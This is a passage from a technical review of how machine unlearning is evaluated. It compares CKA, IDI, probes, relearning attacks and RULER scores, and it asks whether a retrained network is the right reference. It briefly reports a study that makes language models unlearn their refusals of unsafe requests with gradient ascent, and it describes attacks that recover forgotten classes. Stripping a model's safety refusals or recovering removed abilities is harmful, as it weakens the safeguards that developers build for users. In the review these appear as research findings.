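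The limit is more informative for EC. The EC network is at an angle of 67° to the original and the retrained network is at 30°, so the EC and retrained networks are at least 37° apart and their CKA is at most about 0.80. The original network's CKA with the retrained one is 0.86. By CKA, EC therefore made the network less similar to a retrained one, even though its IDI is almost the same as the retrained network's.

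Both can be true because, with 100 forgotten classes, Y records only whether an image belongs to any of them, not which one. A network could mix Rottweilers with retained dogs, which lowers IDI, and still arrange the forgotten classes very differently from a retrained network. IDI would also fail to detect a network that kept Rottweilers apart from the other forgotten classes but not from retained ones.

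#### A summary score that retraining would lose

Lee and colleagues summarise their results with a harmonic mean of nine scores, one of which is 100 minus the percentage CKA with the original network. EC has the highest mean, 85.8. They do not report a mean for the retrained network, but their formula gives 57.3, because the network's high CKA lowers the result. This is lower than the means for EC, contrastive unlearning, SCRUB and even SalUn, which has lost half of the original's retain accuracy.

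They also chose each method's settings to maximise this mean, so the search favoured settings that moved the model away from the original, whether or not retraining would do the same.

#### The agreement with IDI varies between experiments

The same study includes three other experiments with both measures. This table gives the rank correlation between IDI and each reading of CKA, calculated from the published scores, where 1 means that the two rank the methods identically and −1 that they rank them in opposite order:

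| Experiment | Lower CKA is better | Closer to the retrained network's CKA is better |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 random classes | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes closest to CUB | −0.12 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | −0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, 100 random classes, Swin-Tiny | −0.87 | 0.87 |

IDI supports "lower is better" only in the first experiment. Much of the change comes from SalUn and random labelling, which always have low CKA but often have a poor IDI. Without them, "lower is better" correlates with IDI at 0.57 to 0.74 in the three ResNet-50 experiments, but the correlation is still negative for Swin-Tiny, at −0.74. All these correlations are rough because each experiment has only eight or ten methods.

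The CIFAR-100 result for random labelling shows that a low CKA can be misleading. Random labelling had the lowest CKA of the ten methods, 0.45, but the highest IDI, 0.93. The network still labelled 98% of the retain set correctly, so it was not damaged, but it also labelled 31% of the forget set correctly.

In the experiment with the classes closest to CUB, COLA and DUCK had almost the same CKA with the original model (0.86), so no rule based on that score could have distinguished them. However, COLA's IDI score was 0.80 and DUCK's was 0.21.

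Lee and colleagues report IDI as absolute values, which hide whether a network has kept too much information or lost too much. They give SCAR an IDI of 6.13 on Swin-Tiny, but its retain accuracy is 0.1%, so the true value is almost certainly negative. IDI also varies widely for the same method. Jeon and colleagues measured 0.04 for COLA after removing five ImageNet classes, compared with 0.87 here after removing 100. The number of classes or the way each group tuned the method may explain the difference.

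### Clusters that disappear while the class stays readable

The silhouette score measures how tightly a class clusters. For one image, let a be its average distance to the other images of its class and b its average distance to the images of the nearest other class. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette of a class is the average over its images. It is near 1 for a tight, isolated cluster, around 0 when the class overlaps with another, and negative when its images lie closer to another class than to their own.

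Habbati and colleagues found a silhouette of about 0.6 to 0.7 for CIFAR-10 classes in the original networks. It was still 0.62 after SalUn, although forget accuracy was 0%, and −0.09 after retraining. CKA showed the same pattern in this case. At the last block, CKA with the original network on airplanes was 0.57 to 0.62 for SalUn, depending on the seed, and 0.21 for the retrained network.

The experiment tested whether SalUn benefits from updating only the weights that matter most for the forget set. Updating a random selection of the same size, or every weight, made no meaningful difference to how much of the class remained. The researchers attribute this to the gradients, since about 92% of their squared magnitude was already in the later layers before any selection.

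On CIFAR-100 the tests disagreed. Besides the linear probe, Habbati and colleagues used a five-image version of the nearest-centre test, in which they averaged the features of five forgotten images and checked how many other images of the class lay closest to that average.

| Network | Nearest-centre accuracy (%) | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.9 | – |
| Retrained | 25.4 | 87.4 |
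| SalUn | 25.5 | 92.5 |
| SalUn's training objective, early layers only | 59.0 | 92.2 |

SalUn matches retraining exactly on the nearest-centre test, but the class is slightly easier to read with the probe than in a retrained network. The last row is from a version that changed only the layers before the final block and final layer. It also cut forget accuracy to between 0 and 4%, but left most of the cluster in place.

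Habbati and colleagues conclude that updates to the later layers can make a network's geometry look like that of a retrained network without erasing anything. This is a reasonable warning about any test based on distances, including CKA. But the probe also reaches 87.4% on the retrained network, so most of its success on CIFAR-100 comes from features learned on other classes. Only the remaining five points are evidence that SalUn has kept information about the forgotten class.

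### Relearning from five images

A linear probe may use thousands of labelled images of the forgotten class. Yong and colleagues also tried an attack that needs only five. They fine-tuned each network on five airplanes until it recognised 90% of the airplanes in the test set:

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retain test accuracy at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
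| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D recover the class sooner than any retrained network and keep more of their other abilities. This is the best evidence in the study that what remains of the class in their features matters in practice.

SCRUB's recovery in four or five epochs is not comparable. Its retain accuracy of 0% suggests that the network classifies every image as an airplane, which gets all the airplanes right. Fine-tuning only on airplanes pushes any network towards doing this, and the retrained networks had also lost about half of their retain accuracy by the time they reached 90% on airplanes.

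CKA does not predict these outcomes. POUR-D has a higher CKA with the retrained networks than SSD does, but relearns the class in about half the time. Amnesiac has a CKA of only 0.087 with the retrained networks and does not recover the class within the epochs allowed. A score below the retraining interval therefore shows that a network differs from retrained ones, but not whether the forgotten class is easier or harder to recover from it.

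The probe does no better. It classifies airplanes equally well from the features of SSD and POUR-D, and better from Amnesiac's than from either. Amnesiac's features apparently let a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled airplanes recognise the class, but help little when only five are available. With three runs per method, the exact numbers of epochs are uncertain, but the difference between recovering and not recovering is unlikely to be due to chance.

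### Recovery without any real images

Probes, IDI and relearning all use real images of the forgotten class, so a successful recovery may partly reflect new learning. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, raise this objection and propose a test that avoids it. Their procedure needs only the unlearned network and the name of the forgotten class:

1. Generate random feature vectors and let the network's final layer classify them.
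2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the layer assigns to it most confidently, with that label.
3. Take the vectors it assigns least confidently, which probably lie near the boundaries between classes, and label them as the forgotten class.
4. Train only the final layer on these artificial examples.
5. Test the result on real images.

The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten class afterwards, in per cent, for ResNet-18:

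| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 23.1 | 69.3 | 30.6 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 | 44.2 |

On CIFAR-10, SCRUB is again level with retraining and SalUn is far above it, which agrees with the probes and IDI. On CIFAR-100, the two methods swap order. The test's result for a method can therefore reverse from one dataset to another, as it does with CKA and IDI.

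Even a network that never saw the class recognises a third or more of its images after this treatment. Dehghani and colleagues found that when a network assigns real images of a forgotten class to retained classes, it tends to do so with low confidence. Relabelling the low-confidence region therefore captures many of these images, whether or not the network retains any information about the class. So they subtract the score of a network retrained without that class and treat only the excess as evidence of incomplete forgetting.

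That correction assumes that the retrained network has no information about the class. *Suppression or Deletion* showed that this assumption is doubtful for networks that start from pretrained weights. If it fails, an unlearned network can match its retrained control on every recovery test even though the class is easy to restore in both.

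## Whether the retrained network is the right standard

Probes, relearning tests and CKA give conflicting results about which unlearning methods work, but researchers calibrate most of these tests against the score of a network retrained without the class. The usual reason is that a network that never saw the class cannot carry any influence from it, so matching that network is a natural way to define removal. The three main objections are that some networks seem to forget well without matching the retrained one, some methods cannot match it, and it may be the wrong target for some purposes.

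### The case for the standard

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual formal version. Training is random, so retraining without the forget set can produce many different networks, and so can unlearning. For every set R of possible networks, the definition requires

$$\Pr[\theta_r \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_u \in R] + \delta, \qquad \Pr[\theta_u \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in R] + \delta$$

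If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no property can be more than about 1.1 times as likely in one group as in the other. The property could be having a forget-set CKA below 0.7, or relearning cats within 20 epochs. A method that met the definition would therefore do about as well on every test as retraining does, so nobody would have to decide which test matters most.

A tester cannot check every possible R for a deep network and can only look for violations. Even that takes several retrained networks, because the definition compares two groups of networks rather than one θu with one θr.

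The standard also gives a realistic target when some ability remains. Cai and colleagues found that a new classifier can recognise many images of a class that the network never saw. Requiring 0% accuracy would mean destroying features that the network learned from other classes.

### Transformers that forget without matching

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* describes networks that did well on output-level tests although their features did not necessarily move closer to those of a retrained network. The CKA experiment applied two unlearning methods, fine-tuning and NegGrad+, to ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny, vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. In the benchmark's main experiments, the forget set had 3,000 images, split equally among those the network seemed to have memorised least, moderately and most.

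The three networks differed mainly in their later layers. In ViT-Small, the differences appeared abruptly in the last blocks and the final normalisation layer. In Swin-Tiny, which processes an image at progressively coarser scales, they grew in stages. At some layers, the unlearned network θu was no more similar to the retrained network θr than the original network θo was. Yet NegGrad+ raised the Tug-of-War score, which measures how closely two networks' accuracies agree, from 0.67 to as much as 0.98 on Swin-Tiny. The researchers conclude that unlearning can succeed without reproducing a retrained network's representations.

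This conclusion depends on defining success by accuracy and membership inference, and a network can do well on both without changing its features much. There was also little for CKA to detect in this experiment. The researchers chose the forgotten images by memorisation rather than by class, so the retrained networks still learned all 100 classes and labelled roughly 70% of the forgotten images correctly. θo and θr also started from the same weights. The results include no retraining interval, so a small difference between θu and θr might be no larger than that between two retrained networks.

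### Training in several stages

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that local methods such as gradient ascent, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, cannot reliably match retraining. They count a network as matching if the average squared difference between its predictions and the retrained network's is at most ε.

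The proof uses linear regression with more weights than training examples:

1. Train one model on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another on B and then on A. Each stage fits its own data while keeping the weights close to those from the previous stage. The two models have seen the same data but end with different weights. Call the difference $\Delta_0$.
2. Apply gradient ascent with step size η to both models, using the same k forgotten examples, whose inputs form the table $X_U$.
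3. Subtract one model's update from the other's. The labels cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^{\top} X_U$$

4. Split $\Delta_0$ into two parts. The part in directions that the forgotten examples span grows at every step, and the rest stays the same.
5. The models' predictions on new data therefore move apart exponentially. Once their average squared difference exceeds 4ε, at least one of them must be more than ε from any single retrained model.

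If the difference lies along a direction in which M has the value 0.1, it grows by 10% per step and is about 117 times as large after 50 steps.

The theorem alone is less damaging than it sounds. In this linear model, gradient ascent eventually moves the predictions away from any fixed target, even with only one training order. Nobody would run it for that long in practice, so the first few steps matter most.

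Yu and colleagues tested this on five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each on instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last. They then made each model unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent or one of two related methods.

In Llama 3.1 8B, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals came first in training, but by only 2.9 when they came last. Forgetting was slowest for the most recent material in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The loss of accuracy in mathematics varied by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

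The training order even affected what the model forgot. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3.2 3B two phrasings of each unsafe answer and made it unlearn one of them. The other phrasing survived with four of the six training orders, but both became unlikely with the remaining two.

A defender of the standard can reply that the retrained model should go through the same stages in the same order as the original. The order is then part of the training recipe, like the architecture, and each original model has a well-defined target. A tester who knows the training history can use that target. A local method without access to that history still can't identify the right target, so the result limits what such methods can guarantee but doesn't change what counts as removal.

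It also leaves out methods that use the retain set, such as fine-tuning and SCRUB. Many of the image classifiers in the CKA experiments learned all their classes together from random weights, so they had no separate stages to reorder. The argument is more relevant to classifiers that start from pretrained weights.

### Forgetting examples and forgetting a concept

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish between two aims that researchers call unlearning. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their stricter sense, removes the whole concept those examples represent.

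Suppose the forget set contains 500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 cat photographs. The reference for untraining is a network retrained on the other 4,500 cats and all the other classes. It will still recognise cats, probably including most of the 500 left out of its training. The reference for unlearning is a network retrained without any cats, even though the unlearning method receives only 500 of them.

Methods that achieve the first aim can fail at the second. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on removing corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a complete list of corrupted examples failed badly when the forget set contained only some of them.

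The two aims coincide when the forget set contains every example of the concept. This is usually true in class unlearning, so for a network trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, the same θr is the standard for both. The transformer experiment is a case of untraining, which is another reason not to apply its conclusion directly to whole classes.

#### Pretrained networks

The two aims again need different references if a network starts from pretrained weights that already reflect the forgotten class, as Swin-T did. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then retrained on CIFAR-10 without cats is a correct reference for removing the CIFAR-10 cat photographs, but it is too lenient for forgetting cats in general because ImageNet includes several breeds of domestic cat.

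Pretraining changes the target a good deal, even when the aim is only to remove particular photographs. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, pretrained Transformers retrained without 3,000 CIFAR-10 images still correctly labelled 86 to 94% of them, compared with 50 to 63% for ResNet-18.

In principle, the solution is to remove the class from the pretraining data as well. Yong and colleagues came close to this by pretraining on CIFAR-100, which has no airplane class, before making the model forget airplanes. This approach is usually impossible for large language models, because researchers neither control the original training data nor know which examples produced a given behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget set might not have been part of that data at all. In such cases there may be no retrained network to compare with, and a tester has to measure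 the model's remaining ability directly.

### Why CKA does not suit single images

A privacy request usually concerns a few photographs, but CKA needs a large group. On a forget set of one image it is undefined, because centring sets all the features to zero. With two images it is always 1, provided each network gives them different features. Centring places the two at equal distances on opposite sides of their mean, so both networks' Gram matrices have the same pattern:

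$$K \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding other images makes the score meaningful but almost independent of the image in question. In a sample of 5,000, one image affects 0.04% of the entries in the Gram matrix. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CKA is not sensitive enough to test single-image unlearning, which they leave as an open problem.

Removing a single image may also leave very little to detect. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score, which is the probability that a network labels an image correctly if it trained on the image, minus the same probability if it did not. For a typical tabby, the two probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.97, so the original network is already close to what retraining without the image would produce. For a cat that someone mislabelled "chair", they might be 0.95 and 0.01. Estimating the score requires training many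 networks with and without the image, but it does measure that image's influence. A whole class is easier to test because its images share features that a network learns from all of them, and CKA can compare thousands of them at once.

### Substitutes for retraining

Kim and colleagues took 4,667 minutes, or about 78 hours, to retrain a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Methods that use only the forget set took 25 to 34 minutes. Most methods that also use the retain set took between 5 and 15 hours, and fine-tuning took 20 hours. It may still be reasonable to retrain once to audit a method, but not after every request.

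#### Distance from the original

Kim and colleagues suggest that measuring CKA between the unlearned model θu and the original model θo could replace comparison with a retrained network, with lower similarity indicating more unlearning. Le and colleagues use the same idea in one version of RUS. Kim and colleagues also say that a reliable test without a retrained network remains an open challenge.

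Damage to the network also increases the distance. Random labelling on ImageNet would score as excellent forgetting under this substitute, although the network's CKA with the retrained one was only 0.05 to 0.06 and its retain accuracy was 14%.

RUS partly guards against this by including retain-set CKA, but gradient ascent still scored well in the version without a retrained reference. Lee and colleagues' rankings change sharply if the aim is to match the retrained network's distance from the original.

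If the features of the forgotten class have hardly changed from the original network, and retraining is known to change them a lot in similar networks, the unlearning method has probably failed. A large change is much weaker evidence that the method worked, because the tester still does not know how far retraining would have moved the features, or in which direction.

#### Nearest retained neighbours

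Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, propose a score called M₄ that uses only the unlearned network and the division of the data into forgotten and retained records. It works one record at a time:

1. Find the retained record whose features are most similar to those of forgotten record x, by cosine similarity. Call that similarity $s_f(x)$.
2. For every retained record x′, find the similarity to its own nearest retained neighbour, $s_r(x')$.
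3. Compute the share of retained records with a similarity no higher than that of x:

$$M_4(x) = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x' \in D_r} \mathbf{1}\left[s_r(x') \le s_f(x)\right]$$

where $D_r$ is the retain set and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the retained records have similarities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.97 and the forgotten one has 0.96, its score is 0.75. Cosma and Finke average the scores over the forget set and treat 0.50 as the target. They interpret a higher value as remaining memorisation and a lower one as a sign that the method has pushed the records too far away.

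They tested four unlearning methods on ten datasets of tabular records, such as incomes and medical data, with 1, 5 or 10% of the records forgotten. The average was slightly above 0.50 in all 12 combinations of method and percentage, but the difference was never significant in their main analysis. On each dataset, retrained networks gave distributions similar to those of the unlearned networks, so deviations from 0.50 reflected the data more than any failure to forget.

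A score of 0.50 is also weak evidence of success. If the forget set is a random sample, the original network should score about 0.50 however much it has memorised, because it trained on both the forgotten and the retained records. Leaving the network unchanged would therefore give a very good score, as with AGR on ImageNet. The original networks in the image experiments did score between 0.49 and 0.51. Cosma and Finke take this as a sign of little or no detectable memorisation, but a network that had memorised every image equally would get the same result.

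M₄ is better at detecting unusual changes. When ResNet-18 had to forget 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, M₄ fell to 0.16 after NegGrad+ and 0.37 after SCRUB. Both methods had moved the forgotten images unusually far from the retained ones.

In another experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to classify gender from photographs of 158 people, and the forget set contained every photograph of certain people. Before unlearning, M₄ was 0.94 with 1% of the data in the forget set, 0.77 with 5% and 0.73 with 10%. With the 1% forget set, gradient ascent lowered M₄ only to 0.91 and fine-tuning to 0.87, while SCRUB lowered it to 0.24.

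Cosma and Finke conclude that the original network had memorised individual identities, but the score may not support this conclusion. If the network grouped photographs by person, a retained photograph would often have a close neighbour showing the same person. A forgotten photograph would have no such neighbour among the retained ones, so M₄ should fall below 0.50. A high value could instead mean that the chosen people have typical faces that lie in crowded parts of the feature space.

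The same difficulty applies to cats. In θo they form a separate cluster, far from any retained image, so M₄ would probably be close to 0 before unlearning. In θr they often lie between the retained clusters, so M₄ may be below 0.50 there too. A target of 0.50 therefore does not suit whole classes, and a tester would need θr to find the right target.

*RULER* also includes a score, M₂, that does use a retrained network. M₂ is the average cosine similarity between θu and θr on forgotten records minus the median similarity on retained records, so it is negative if the forgotten records match less well. It was significantly negative in 10 of the 12 combinations, though the gaps were at most 0.005.

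The result is fragile. Replacing the median with the mean reversed the sign in five cases, and training in small batches reversed it for three of the four methods. Cosine similarity between networks also changes if one network's features rotate, so θo and θr must start from the same seed. Their similarity averaged 0.993 with matching seeds, while retrained networks with different seeds averaged 0.431. CKA avoids this problem but cannot score individual records.

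### Privacy, ability and recovery

For privacy, retraining is the right standard. The owner wants the released network to reveal nothing it learned from the deleted photographs, and θr learned everything it can do with cats from other data. The standard also detects excessive changes. If a network handles cats as no retrained network would, an observer may be able to tell that its owner removed the cat photographs.

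A mismatch in the features does little harm if users see only the predicted labels. It matters more if the owner publishes the weights or lets others use the features. Cosma and Finke mention programming interfaces, transfer learning and retrieval systems as cases where outsiders may have access to the features. An owner who expects such access, or cannot rule out a leak, has good reason to test the features as well as the outputs.

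Removing an ability is a different aim. Developers may want a language model to lose knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, wherever the model learned it. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that membership inference is unsuitable here, since the attack can fail on every forgotten example while the model keeps the knowledge. A retrained network can also be too weak a standard, because it may learn the same knowledge from the remaining data. Their stricter definition of unlearning has the same limit, since it compares the model with a network retrained without the relevant examples. They exclude general abilities such as detecting edges, which a network can learn from almost any image.

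For such purposes the developer needs a fixed limit on what the model can do, even under determined probing. But pushing the model below the retrained network's level on the forgotten class may damage abilities that come from data the developer is entitled to keep. If a network trained only on dogs and foxes can recognise most cats, removing a model's ability to recognise cats will probably make it worse at recognising dogs and foxes.

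A network that does not match retraining can also resist recovery better than retrained networks do. Yong and colleagues' Amnesiac network was far from the retrained networks by CKA, yet it resisted relearning from five airplane photographs better than they did. With thousands of labelled airplanes, the retrained networks resisted better, and a linear probe identified the class more easily from Amnesiac's features than from theirs. A standard for recovery therefore has to specify how many examples the attacker has and how much of the network they can retrain.
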